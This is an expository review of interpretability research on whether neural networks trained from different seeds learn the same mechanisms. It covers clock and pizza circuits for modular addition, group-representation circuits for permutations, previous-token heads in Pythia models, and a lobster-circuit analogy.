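Their account starts with single neurons. A neuron's preactivation is the sum it has before it applies ReLU. In what McCracken and colleagues call a simple neuron, this is one wave in a plus one wave in b, with the same frequency:

cos(w(a − s)) + cos(w(b − t))

Here w is 360° × k/p, as before, and s and t are the values of a and b to which the neuron responds most strongly. The neuron's output weight for each answer c is proportional to cos(w(c − s − t)), so the weight is largest for the answer s + t.

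Suppose a neuron has s = 8 and t = 6 on an ordinary clock dial. For the question 8 + 6, its preactivation reaches its maximum of 2, and the neuron supports the right answer, which is also 2. For 8 + 7, its preactivation is still 1.87, and it again gives most support to 2, although the right answer is 3. A neuron with s = 8 and t = 7 responds more strongly to this question and supports 3. Single neurons are unreliable, but the sum over many neurons with different values of s and t peaks at the right answer. He et al. describe a similar process in their two-layer modular addition networks as majority voting.

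Nanda and colleagues modeled the neurons as already containing products of a coordinate of a and a coordinate of b. The simple neuron model changes the clock account because a simple neuron doesn't multiply these coordinates before its ReLU.

Neurons with different frequencies look different when their preactivations are plotted against 0, 1, 2 and so on. McCracken and colleagues remove this difference by reordering the numbers. With p = 59 and a frequency of 17, the right order is 0, 7, 14, 21 and so on, because 17 × 7 = 119, which is one more than 2 × 59. In this order, the preactivation is a single smooth wave. They did this for a neuron from a network without attention and for neurons from Models A and B, the published pizza and clock networks of Zhong and colleagues. After the remapping, the neurons from all three networks had a frequency of 1 and looked much the same.

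The neuron responds similarly to numbers that are close together in the new order. For a frequency of 17, the nearest neighbors of 2 are 54 and 9, followed by 47 and 16. These numbers are spaced 7 apart modulo 59, like a coset modulo 7, but they don't form an exact coset because 7 doesn't divide 59. If 2 is the right answer and gets a logit of 1, then 54 and 9 get 0.99, and 47 and 16 get 0.98. McCracken and colleagues call such a run of neighbors an approximate coset.

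For Model A's three main frequencies, with two neighbors on each side, the approximate cosets around the answer 2 are:

| Frequency | Step between neighbors | Approximate coset around 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 7 | 47, 54, 2, 9, 16 |
| 3 | 20 | 21, 41, 2, 22, 42 |
| 44 | 4 | 53, 57, 2, 6, 10 |

Only 2 is in all three. If each circle contributed an ideal cosine of equal size, 2 would get a total logit of 3, and the next highest answers, 22 and 41, would each get 1.94.

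The general algorithm is to pick a few frequencies, use neurons of each frequency to support an approximate coset that contains the answer, and add up the support. McCracken and colleagues compare it to breadth-first search, a method for exploring a network of connections, which programmers can write with different data structures. Similarly, clock circuits and pizza circuits can both support an approximate coset. This view doesn't contradict the measurements of Zhong and colleagues. The disagreement is partly over the word "algorithm", which Zhong and colleagues used for the operations on each circle and McCracken and colleagues use for the strategy of the whole network.

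### How many frequencies a network needs

A wrong answer can score nearly as high as the right one only if the two are close on every circle. Each extra circle with a random frequency divides the chance of this by a roughly constant factor, and the number of wrong answers grows in proportion to p, so the number of circles needed should grow with the logarithm of p.

McCracken and colleagues turn this into a formula. Let m be the number of frequencies, so that the right answer's total logit is m. Let δ be the required lead over every wrong answer, as a fraction of m, and let ρ be the required probability of achieving that lead with randomly chosen frequencies. Then it is enough that

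m > [2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1].

For p = 59, ρ = 0.95 and δ = 0.1, the numerator is 8.16 + 4.61 = 12.76 and the denominator is 3.45 − 1 = 2.45. Their ratio is 5.2, so six frequencies are enough. With at least 95 percent probability, the right answer would then have a total logit of 6 and every wrong answer less than 5.4. Doubling p adds only about 0.6 to the ratio.

McCracken and colleagues' derivation is approximate, although they present the result as a theorem. They assume that every circle contributes equally and replace each cosine with a parabola, which is accurate only near the peak. The number their formula gives is also only sufficient, so a network may work with fewer. Model A's three frequencies would give a lead of 1.06 out of 3, or 35 percent, in the idealized calculation above.

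Experiments supported the prediction about growth. McCracken and colleagues trained transformers on moduli from 7 to 4,013 and networks without attention on moduli from 3 to 4,999. In all the architectures, the number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve.

Some networks don't fit this pattern. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer and no trained embeddings used every available frequency, which would be 29 for p = 59. Adding either a trained embedding or a second hidden layer reduced the number to a handful, and the researchers don't know why. The two-layer network of He and colleagues also used every frequency, and *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same for adding pairs of remainders modulo 3 and 5, which is equivalent to addition modulo 15 by the exact Chinese remainder theorem.

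Other exceptions use only one frequency. In *Beyond Neural Collapse*, Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) describe networks for p = 97 whose embeddings and output weights each settled on a single circle. They argue that spreading the answers over many dimensions would lower the loss only slightly, while using one circle reduces the weight decay penalty by an amount that grows with the number of answers. McCracken and colleagues had found that single-frequency networks were possible but rare. The number of frequencies therefore depends on the architecture and training settings as well as on p, and a network with one frequency, or with all of them, fits the general algorithm only loosely.

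### How well real neurons fit

The general algorithm depends on networks having simple neurons. McCracken and colleagues tested whether they do by fitting waves to the preactivations, replacing the real values with the fitted ones, and checking whether the network still answered every question correctly. They ran the test on ten seeds for each combination of ten learning rates and many strengths of weight decay. In a large share of the combinations, all ten networks kept 100 percent accuracy. This is good evidence that the neurons in those networks are simple, because the test could easily have failed.

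The fit varied across networks and layers. In networks without attention, simple waves in a and b were enough at every depth. In transformers, they were enough only in the first layer after attention, and many neurons in later layers also contained a wave in a + b. Some neurons in narrow networks mixed in a second frequency, but this became less common as width increased. About a quarter of the runs in one large set also had neurons that combined several related frequencies. However, deleting these neurons hardly changed the accuracy in the one network the researchers examined in detail.

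Training on modular addition doesn't always produce simple neurons. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows that a network with one hidden neuron can fail to settle on one frequency. This limits how general a proof could be, but it is weak evidence about the networks McCracken and colleagues studied, most of which had hundreds or thousands of neurons.

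### The disc and the torus

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues took the simple neuron model further by looking at all the neurons of one frequency together. For each question, the preactivations of these neurons are a list of numbers, which one can treat as the coordinates of a point. The shape that the points for all the questions form shows what information the neurons have about a and b. Three shapes matter here:

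- **Circle.** The position depends only on a + b. This is what the clock would produce by adding the angles.
- **Disc.** The coordinates are cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. This is the pizza's midpoint at twice the scale.
- **Torus.** The coordinates are cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. The shape is the surface of a doughnut, with one angle for the position around the ring and another for the position around the tube.

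The disc keeps less information than the torus. Opposite pairs such as 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 all land at the center of the disc but have separate positions on the torus.

Which shape a network forms depends on s and t, the values to which its neurons respond most strongly. If s = t in every neuron, then

cos(w(a − s)) + cos(w(b − s)) = (cos wa + cos wb) cos ws + (sin wa + sin wb) sin ws.

The question affects this only through the two sums in parentheses, so the points form a disc no matter how many neurons there are. If s and t vary independently from neuron to neuron, all four coordinates matter and the points form a torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues call the first case phase alignment and prove that, under their assumptions, these are the two outcomes. Simple neurons can't produce the clock's circle, because they contain no products of a's and b's coordinates.

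Phase alignment also affects the logits. After the ReLU, averaging over many aligned neurons with evenly spread values of s gives the pizza formula, in which the logits shrink as the midpoint of a and b approaches the center. Averaging over neurons with independent values of s and t gives a multiple of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the clock formula. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network with independent phases gives the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. A network can therefore have the logits of a clock without adding angles before its ReLU layer.

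### Tests on trained networks

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared four architectures: transformers with constant attention, transformers with ordinary attention, and two networks without attention, MLP-Add and MLP-Concat. MLP-Add receives the sum of the two embeddings, while MLP-Concat receives them concatenated.

For Models A and B, they first calculated the principal components of the preactivations of each model's neurons at one frequency. Two components accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation in both models, as in MLP-Add, and the points formed a disc. In MLP-Concat, four components accounted for about 25 percent each, as a torus would require. The angles ws and wt must typically agree to within about 11° for less than 1 percent of the variation to lie outside the disc. If the angles were unrelated, half would lie outside it.

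This is the most convincing evidence for the claim, because Zhong and colleagues presented Model B as a clock. The total activation of its neurons was also highest when a and b were close together on the circle, and fell as the two numbers moved apart. Zhong and colleagues had considered this pattern typical of a pizza.

To test whether such networks were typical, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each architecture, or 2,812 in total. (One sentence in their main text could mean 703 altogether, but the appendix twice gives 703 as the number per architecture.) For each neuron, they found the question that activated it most strongly, which has a = b if the phases align. They also calculated the center of mass of its activations over all questions, which is less sensitive to noise. They compared the architectures using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is zero for identical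 distributions and grows as they diverge.

The appendix gives the following MMDs. The last two columns are for the measures that Zhong and colleagues designed to separate clocks from pizzas. Numbers can be compared only within a column.

| Networks compared | Strongest question | Center of mass | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and ordinary attention | 0.034 | 0.021 | 0.775 | 0.208 |
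| MLP-Add and constant attention | 0.097 | 0.058 | 1.273 | 0.753 |
| MLP-Add and ordinary attention | 0.124 | 0.069 | 0.969 | 0.708 |
| MLP-Concat and constant attention | 0.199 | 0.213 | 1.350 | 1.226 |
| MLP-Concat and ordinary attention | 0.172 | 0.195 | 1.236 | 1.099 |

The main text gives slightly lower values for the two attention types, 0.0237 for the strongest question and 0.0181 for the center of mass. With either set of values, the two kinds of transformer are much closer to each other than to either kind of network without attention. Even the smallest of these differences is statistically significant, but the researchers sampled 20,000 points from each distribution, and a test on that many points can detect differences too small to matter.

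The comparison with MLP-Add is less clear. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also measured how far each neuron's peak was from the line a = b. Using the center of mass, the transformers' MMDs from MLP-Add were 0.77 with constant attention and 0.75 with ordinary attention, while their MMDs from MLP-Concat were 0.70 and 0.64. On this measure, the transformers are slightly closer to MLP-Concat, the network that forms a torus. This is partly because all of MLP-Add's distances are zero, so even a small spread in the other networks counts as a large difference.

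The last test used Betti numbers, which count the separate pieces, loops and enclosed hollows in a shape. A disc has 1, 0 and 0, a circle has 1, 1 and 0, and a torus has 1, 2 and 1. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues calculated them for networks with one, two and three layers, with 100 seeds per model. In the first layer, MLP-Add and both kinds of transformer mostly had the Betti numbers of a disc, and MLP-Concat had those of a torus. In later layers, the transformers and MLP-Add had those of either a disc or a circle, while MLP-Concat went directly from those of a torus to those of a circle.

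Betti numbers can't show on their own that a network computes midpoints, because a disc has the same Betti numbers as a line or a solid ball. The software also has trouble finding small holes. Some logits seemed to form discs, but in every case the researchers checked by hand, the shape was a ring with a small hole. *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026) used the same technique to track how loops emerge as networks learn modular arithmetic.

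### The older measures and Model B

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance, the measures Zhong and colleagues used, actually measure phase alignment. This would explain how the measures could separate two kinds of transformer that are so similar. MLP-Add scores at the pizza end of both measures and MLP-Concat at the clock end, although neither has any attention. Transformers with ordinary attention fall between these extremes, and their scores depend on how far their neurons' peaks move from the line a = b and on how well their frequencies work together. Transformers with constant attention stay closer to MLP-Add because they have more difficulty learning different phases for a and b.

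This explanation is plausible for distance irrelevance, which is computed only from the logits. The averages above show that independent phases give logits that follow the clock formula, so a high score doesn't show that a network adds angles.

The difference in gradient symmetricity is harder to explain away. The MMD between the two kinds of transformer is 0.775 on this measure, which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues label a very strong difference. Transformers with ordinary attention are almost as far from those with constant attention as from MLP-Add. In the appendix, the researchers also conclude that the transformers are "far from vector addition", which is hard to reconcile with their claim in the main text that the transformers' first layer forms the disc that vector addition produces.

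Model B's behavior under ablation is also hard to explain. With its circles isolated, it showed none of Model A's weakness on nearly opposite pairs, although a perfect disc in its first layer should have caused the same problem. This may be because ordinary attention does some multiplying. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe attention as a weak nonlinearity and report that a few neurons in these transformers contain a wave in a + b as well as the two simple waves. Such neurons could supply the answer where the disc gives almost no signal. Repeating the ablation without these neurons would test this, but the paper includes no such experiment.

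The claim that the clock never arises therefore seems too strong when applied to whole networks. In *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues give a more moderate version, in which both kinds of transformer have pizza-like neurons in the first layer and clock-like interactions in the later layers and logits. On this account, Zhong and colleagues' main mistake was to attribute the multiplication to attention, when most of it takes place in the ReLU layers.

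### How much "one algorithm" means

Parts of the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem are nearly general enough to fit almost any solution. McCracken and colleagues prove that simple neurons in the first layer are active only on approximate cosets. But their definition allows an approximate coset of any size, and a single wave is positive on about half of all numbers. They acknowledge that every sinusoidal function satisfies the theorem. The theorem therefore adds little to the finding that the neurons are sinusoidal.

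The resemblance to the exact theorem is also loose. Modulo 15, determining the answer takes both the circle with three points and the circle with five. Modulo 59, every circle has a separate point for each number, so one circle is enough to determine the answer, and the others only increase the correct answer's margin over wrong ones.

McCracken and colleagues also count opposite results as support for their account. With moduli 89 and 91, all frequencies appeared about equally often in trained networks, which they take as strong evidence that prime and composite moduli lead to the same algorithm. With modulus 66, frequencies that give exact cosets appeared more often than others, which they take as strong evidence that networks tend to follow the theorem. Their account fits both results, so it doesn't predict which frequencies will be more common in a network.

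The description rules out networks that memorize a table of answers or that add digits and carry. Such networks would not have simple neurons, and replacing their preactivations with waves would ruin their accuracy. Independently trained networks of several architectures pass this test, which is informative whether or not the name is a good one.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues make a more specific claim, but they too stretch it to include MLP-Concat. They count the torus and the disc as one family because adding a's coordinates to b's flattens the torus into a disc. However, any group of simple neurons with one frequency is a linear projection of the torus, so this resemblance follows from the form of the neurons and is not a further discovery. The flattening also matters for the computation, since it puts opposite pairs in the same place.

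Most of the differences between seeds remain under both papers' accounts. For example, two transformers with the same architecture can both form discs but use different frequencies. The form of the first-layer neurons seems to carry over between seeds, as does, for a given architecture, roughly how well their phases align. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock and the pizza are no longer a counterexample to the universality hypothesis, but their study covers only modular addition.

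Other researchers have not settled on the unified account. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (Riemenschneider and Frank, 2026) still describes the clock as what the standard transformer learns, and adds in a footnote that other algorithms may emerge in other setups. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) credits McCracken and colleagues with unifying the known addition algorithms, but also cites the clock and the pizza as proof that one task can have several algorithms. Nguyen trained transformers to multiply modulo 113 and found that, after a suitable reordering of the numbers, about 80 percent of seeds used the same method as the clock for addition, with frequencies that differed from seed to seed. Nguyen doesn't report what happened in the other 20 percent.

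## The view that some properties carry over and others do not

Modular addition networks trained from different seeds usually share the form of their neurons but not their frequencies. One can treat this partial overlap as normal and study which properties of a mechanism recur, rather than argue about whether the networks use the same algorithm. The evidence for this view comes mainly from two studies. Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks on a family of mathematical tasks for which they could list the possible circuits in advance. Trott compared attention heads in language models of four sizes, each trained from nine seeds.

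### Groups and their representations

In mathematics, a group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into an element of the same set. One element must leave every element it is combined with unchanged, every element must have an inverse that undoes it, and moving the brackets in a longer combination must not change the result. For example, the whole numbers from 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113. Adding 0 changes nothing, and adding 108 undoes adding 5.

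The permutations of five objects, or ways of rearranging them, form a group called S5. It has 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 elements, and combining two of them means doing one after the other. The order can matter, unlike in addition. Swapping the first two letters of ABC and then the last two gives BCA, while doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CAB.

A representation of a group assigns each element a matrix, a square grid of numbers, so that multiplying the matrices for a and b gives the matrix for their combination, ab. (A network's "internal representations" are something different, namely its activations.) The simplest useful representation for permutations is the sign representation, whose matrices are single numbers. A permutation gets +1 if it can be made with an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. Two odd permutations combine into an even one, which matches (−1)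 × (−1) = +1.

A more informative representation uses five-by-five matrices that record where each object goes. It splits into the trivial representation, which assigns the number 1 to every permutation, and the four-dimensional standard representation. A representation that can't be split is irreducible, and every representation of a finite group is a combination of irreducible ones. S5 has seven irreducible representations: the trivial, the sign, the standard, the "standard-sign" (the standard multiplied by the sign), two with five dimensions, and one with six. The trivial one contains no information about the permutation, which leaves six that a network could use.

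### The proposed algorithm

Chughtai and colleagues propose that networks combine two group elements in three steps:

1. Turn a and b into their matrices in some irreducible representation.
2. Multiply the two matrices to get the matrix for ab.
3. For each candidate answer c, multiply the result by the matrix for the inverse of c, and use the trace of the product (the sum of its diagonal) as the logit for c.

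If c is the right answer, its inverse undoes ab, so their product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace.

In the standard representation, the trace is the number of objects that end up where they started, minus one. The right answer returns all five objects to their places and gets a logit of 4. An answer that is wrong by one swap returns three of them and gets 2. An answer that is wrong by a rotation of three objects gets 1, and no other wrong answer gets more than 0.

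The sign representation can't solve the task alone, because half of the 120 permutations have the same sign as the right answer and would tie with it. But if a network adds the sign logits to those from the standard representation with equal weight, the right answer gets 5 and the best wrong answers get 2, so the lead grows from 2 to 3.

Modular addition is a special case. For an odd modulus, every irreducible representation except the trivial one consists of two-by-two rotation matrices. Multiplying the matrices for a and b gives a rotation by w(a + b), and multiplying by the matrix for the inverse of c rotates back by wc. The trace of the final matrix is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the clock's logit. Each frequency in the clock algorithm is therefore one irreducible representation.

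Step 2 requires multiplication, which ReLUs can do exactly for signs. If s and t are each +1 or −1, then |s + t| − |s − t| = 2st. Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, so four neurons are enough. For larger matrices, Chughtai and colleagues suspect that the ReLUs only approximate the product.

### Evidence from one network

The researchers first analyzed a single network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, trained on S5. It used only the sign and standard representations, with seven neurons for the sign, 119 for the standard, and two that were never active. A weighted sum of the logits predicted from the two representations accounted for 84.8 percent of the variation in the real logits, and replacing the real logits with this sum lowered the loss by 70 percent.

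Ablation showed that the network relied much more on the standard representation's circuit than on the sign representation's. Removing the standard representation's product matrix from the hidden layer raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, worse than the 4.8 expected from random guessing. Removing the sign representation's product matrix raised it only to 0.0009.

It is unsurprising that representations can describe this network, because any list of 120 numbers, one for each permutation, is a combination of the irreducible representations, just as any sound is a combination of pure tones. It is more informative that the network used so few of them. Its embeddings could have spread over 120 dimensions but used only 17, of which 16 belonged to the standard representation and one to the sign representation.

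### What the seed changed

Chughtai and colleagues then trained networks on seven groups: addition modulo 113 and modulo 118, the rotations and reflections of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, the permutations of five and of six objects, and the even permutations of five objects. They trained a one-layer transformer and a simpler network without attention on each group, using four seeds for each combination, for a total of 56 networks. They also trained the simpler network on the permutations of five objects from 50 more seeds.

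They found the three-step algorithm in every network they examined, but the representations varied. These are the results for the eight S5 networks in the main comparison:

| Network | Representations, in the order learned |
|---|---|
| No attention, seed 1 | sign, standard-sign, standard, five-dimensional (a) |
| No attention, seed 2 | sign, standard |
| No attention, seed 3 | sign, standard, five-dimensional (b) |
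| No attention, seed 4 | sign, standard |
| Transformer, seed 1 | sign, standard-sign |
| Transformer, seed 2 | sign, standard-sign |
| Transformer, seed 3 | sign, standard |
| Transformer, seed 4 | sign, standard |

The four transformers are the clearest case. Each has only one representation that can distinguish all 120 permutations, which is the standard representation in two of them and standard-sign in the other two. Removing the standard representation would therefore ruin the performance of the first two and hardly affect the others.

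In the 50 additional runs, the sign and standard representations were the most common. Standard-sign and the two five-dimensional representations appeared less often, at about equal rates, and the six-dimensional one never appeared. Most of these networks used two representations, typically the sign and the standard, but some used more.

The number of representations also depended on the architecture. For addition modulo 113, the networks without attention used between 10 and 15 frequencies, while the transformers used three or four. The researchers had not expected this, because the transformers have more weights.

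The higher counts may be inflated, because the researchers counted any representation whose correlation with the logits exceeded 0.005, a very low threshold. In one network with eleven frequencies, five are doubles of five others: 14 is twice 7, 44 is twice 22, 48 is twice 24, 50 is twice 25, and 41 is equivalent to 72, which is twice 36. ReLUs tend to produce doubled frequencies as a by-product, so some of the eleven may not be separate circuits. This objection doesn't apply to whether a transformer learns standard or standard-sign.

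Chughtai and colleagues expected networks to prefer simple representations, meaning those with few dimensions, and to learn them first. This was only roughly true. In S5, networks learned the sign representation first. The main network learned it after about 250 passes through the training data and the standard representation after about 50,000. But some networks learned five-dimensional representations when a four-dimensional one was enough. For the even permutations of five objects, one network learned a five-dimensional representation before a three-dimensional one. Networks also learned the standard representation more often than standard-sign, although both have four dimensions and standard-sign performs better for a given total size of the weights.

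### Why they accept only weak universality

Chughtai and colleagues conclude that their results support weak universality, because every network drew its circuits from one family that mathematicians can list in full. They reject strong universality because the seed affected which of these circuits a network learned, how many it learned and in what order. In their first S5 network, they had found only two of the six possible circuits. They therefore recommend that researchers check an explanation in many models before treating it as a general account of the behavior.

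The case against strong universality is solid, since a few counterexamples are enough. The case for weak universality depends on whether the three-step algorithm correctly describes all the networks, and the evidence for that is weaker. The algorithm accounted for 39 to 85 percent of the variation in the logits in the four S5 networks without attention, and usually for about half in the networks trained on polygon groups. The researchers attribute the rest to the ReLUs' imperfect multiplication, but others have since proposed a different procedure for networks trained on the same permutations. Two of the 56 networks had much higher test losses than the others, so it's doubtful that they fully learned the task.

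The choice of circuits can be more regular than Chughtai and colleagues' phrase "somewhat arbitrary" suggests. In modular addition with a prime modulus, renumbering the inputs can turn any frequency into any other, so nothing in the task favors one. The representations of S5, the group of permutations of five objects, differ from one another, and networks learn some much more often than others. All four transformers trained on permutations of six objects used the same five-dimensional representation. Someone who had studied one S5 network could therefore reasonably predict that the next would use the sign and standard representations, but that prediction would be about how often those representations appear and would need many runs to support it.

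### Five ways in which mechanisms can correspond

Language models have no equivalent of the list of irreducible representations, so researchers can't simply check which items on it a model has learned. Trott proposes instead to specify the respect in which two mechanisms are supposed to match, and distinguishes five:

- Functional: the components do the same job, wherever they are in the network.
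- Developmental: they appear at a similar point in training, such as after the model has seen 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).
- Positional: they are in the same place, either in absolute terms, such as layer 3, or in relative terms, such as halfway through the network.
- Relational: they interact with other components in the same way.
- Configurational: they correspond to the same region or geometric structure in the space of weights or activations.

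Two components can match in some of these respects and not in others. Neuroscientists already classify cells this way, by gene expression, function, timing of activity or connections, even though no two brains are wired identically.

Trott's example of a promising mechanism is the induction head, an attention head that helps a model continue a repeated sequence. If a text has mentioned Ada Lovelace and the word "Ada" appears again, an induction head attends to the word that followed "Ada" last time and raises the probability of "Lovelace". It relies on a head in an earlier layer that attends to the previous token. Earlier studies found induction heads in models of various sizes. These heads had the same function, appeared at similar points in training and at similar relative depths, and relied on the same kind of earlier head. These similarities cover every kind of correspondence on the list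 except the configurational one.

### Heads that attend to the previous token

Trott tested two of the five kinds, developmental and positional, on previous-token heads. The models came from Pythia, the language model family for which van der Wal and colleagues had trained the additional seeds. Trott used nine seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, and examined all 36 models at 16 points in training. The test sentences came from ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. Trott scored each head by the average share of attention that went from each token to the one just before it, then took the highest-scoring head in each model.

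The timing was very consistent. Previous-token attention began to rise sharply near step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion tokens. A single smooth curve fitted to all 36 models, with training step as its only input, accounted for 95 percent of the variation (R² = 0.95). The average correlation between trajectories was 0.99 for models of the same size trained with different seeds, compared with 0.95 for models of different sizes. In larger models, previous-token attention started rising slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak.

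An R² of 0.95 was fairly easy to reach here because every model went from very little previous-token attention to a lot of it, so any set of curves that rose at about the same time would fit well. The shared timing may come partly from the shared training recipe. All the models used the same batch size, so the study can't separate the effect of the number of steps from that of the amount of text. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy also began to improve around step 1,000, and that the models' encoding of linguistic information was changing fastest at about step 2,000, when the learning rate reached its maximum. Training some models with a different batch size or learning-rate schedule would show whether the heads still develop at the same point in training.

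The heads' positions were much less consistent. In the smallest, six-layer model, the strongest previous-token heads were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Across sizes, there was some sign of a peak in the middle layers, and average attention to previous tokens was lower in later layers, but a researcher couldn't use either pattern to locate the heads in a new model. Position can also be unreliable for other kinds of head. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* that heads in the middle layers of GPT-2-style models were the hardest to match across seeds.

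Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found a similar split while studying how Pythia models handle ambiguous words. "Lamb" means different things in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", so a model has to use the adjective to work out the meaning. In the main version of the smallest model, two heads in layer 3 directed a lot of attention from the noun to the adjective. Disabling their attention made the model's treatment of the two meanings agree less well with human judgments, and disabling two other heads in the same layer had a smaller effect.

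In all nine seeds of this model, attention to the adjective increased most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the head that attended to it most was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. Disabling the layer 3 heads in every seed, based on the original finding, would have missed that head about half the time.

This is not fully independent support for Trott's result. The adjective comes immediately before the noun, so a previous-token head would attend to it anyway. When Rivière and Trott changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two layer 3 heads switched its attention to "of", while the other still attended to "friendly". Both studies also used the same nine seeds, so they may well have detected some of the same heads.

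The split can't be attributed to the starting weights alone, either. Rivière and Trott describe the runs as trained on the same sequence of tokens, but van der Wal and colleagues report that each seed also changed how the training program cut documents into sequences and grouped them into batches. So a head could end up in layer 4 because of its starting weights, the order of the text or both.

### A precedent from lobsters

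Biologists have long known that different circuits can produce the same activity. Trott cites Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), who studied the pyloric rhythm, a repeating pattern that a small cluster of neurons generates in a lobster's stomach system. Three types of neuron fire in a fixed order: a pacemaker (PD), then the LP cell, then the PY cells.

The researchers simulated a simplified circuit with one model cell for each type and seven connections. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, and gave each connection one of five or six strengths, from zero to very strong. They then ran all 20,250,000 combinations:

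| Requirement | Circuits that met it | Share of all circuits |
|---|---|---|
| The cells fire in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20 percent |
| All 15 measured features are also within the range found in 99 real lobsters | 452,516 | 2.2 percent |

The 452,516 realistic circuits had very little in common. All 150 combinations of cells appeared among them, and six of the seven connections took every strength from zero to the maximum. Prinz and colleagues also tried a stricter definition of the behavior, selecting circuits whose 15 features were all within 10 percent of those of a chosen example, but most connections still varied over the whole range.

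Some properties did carry over. The connection from LP to PY had to be weak. On a scale that went up to 100 nanosiemens, it exceeded 3 in only 0.1 percent of the realistic circuits, and it is also weak in real lobsters. Fast and slow circuits used different pacemakers, because the choice of pacemaker largely determined the speed of the rhythm. Studying a single circuit could not have shown that the weak LP-to-PY connection was essential while the strengths of the other six connections were not.

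The analogy with neural networks has limits. Prinz and colleagues simulated every combination on a grid, so their results show which circuits would work, not which ones lobsters develop. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues questioned whether a database of simulated circuits can establish how much real ones vary. The neural network studies don't have this problem, because training produced the circuits that researchers compared.

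Circuits that match under normal conditions may also stop matching when disturbed. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* notes that injecting current into an oscillating circuit can reveal connection strengths that are not apparent from its normal rhythm. Ablation can distinguish neural networks with identical outputs for the same reason.

### Objections to looking for correspondences

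Trott considers five objections to this approach:

| Objection | Trott's reply |
|---|---|
| Interpretability is about understanding individual models, so generalization isn't its concern. | Most of the field does seem to want general results, and its task would be much more manageable if it found them. |
| Automated tools will find the circuits in each new model directly. | Researchers would still need a theory to describe how all those circuits resemble each other and differ. |
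| Previous-token heads are simple, and the models in the study were very similar. | That was deliberate. If generalization is a realistic goal, it should be possible at least here. |
| Doing the same job is enough to make two circuits the same. | It is the minimum. Matches in timing or connections increase confidence that the circuits are the same, and mismatches are informative too. |
| Most models come with only one seed and no record of their training. | This makes the question harder to study but no less important, and a few model families, such as Pythia and OLMo 2, do provide what is needed. |

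If an automated tool could reliably find the circuits in any model, a developer who wanted to know whether a particular product was safe could run the tool on it and would have little practical need for a theory of how models correspond. The theory would still matter for deciding how far to trust the tool, because researchers can test the tool on only some models before using it on others.

The objection about missing seeds is more serious than the reply suggests, as Trott partly admits. Companies and laboratories release models for their own commercial or research reasons, so the available models are not a representative sample of those that could exist. Regularities among Pythia seeds may reflect choices that the developers made once and applied to every run.

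The main gap in the evidence, which the objection about function exposes, is that the previous-token study measured when and where heads attend to the previous token but did not test what they contribute to the models' predictions. Trott accepts that function is probably the only kind of correspondence two circuits strictly need to count as doing the same thing. Rivière and Trott did disable heads, but only in the main versions of two models and not in the nine additional seeds. Disabling the head that attends most to the previous token in each of those seeds would show whether the heads in layer 3 and layer 4 do the same job.

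## Whether the differences lie in the networks or in the analyses

Researchers compare the mechanisms of two networks by comparing descriptions of them, and those descriptions can differ even when the networks don't. Two teams reached different conclusions about the same kind of network, trained on S5, the group of permutations of five objects. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that these networks multiply matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) repeated the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and concluded that the networks use a different mechanism.

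### Circuits built on cosets

The letters ABCDE have 120 permutations, of which 24 leave E in last place. These 24 form a subgroup, a smaller group inside the larger one, because doing any two of them in turn still leaves E last. Following each of the 24 with the same permutation gives a coset of the subgroup. For example, swapping the first and last letters afterwards gives the 24 permutations that put E first. There are five such cosets, one for each place E can end up.

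The permutations also divide into five cosets by which place's letter they move to the front. Stander and colleagues describe a neuron that uses both divisions to help compute whether E comes first after two permutations in a row. If the first permutation moves E to place k and the second moves the letter in place j to the front, then E comes first exactly when j = k.

The neuron receives 2k − 6 from the first permutation and 6 − 2j from the second, so its sum before the ReLU is 2(k − j). Here are three cases in which the first permutation moves E to place 2 and so contributes −2:

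| The second permutation moves to the front the letter in | Its contribution | Sum | Neuron's output | Is E first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| place 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| place 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | no |
| place 4 | −2 | −4 | 0 | no |

When the output is positive, E is not first, and the neuron's output weights favor answers with E somewhere else. An output of zero is ambiguous, because the ReLU also turns negative sums into zero. Of the 25 combinations of j and k, 15 give zero, but E is first in only five of them. A partner neuron with the opposite signs gives a positive output for the other ten. The two outputs add up to |2(k − j)|, which is zero only when E is first. Similar neurons for all 25 combinations of a letter and a place give the network enough information to identify the whole permutation.

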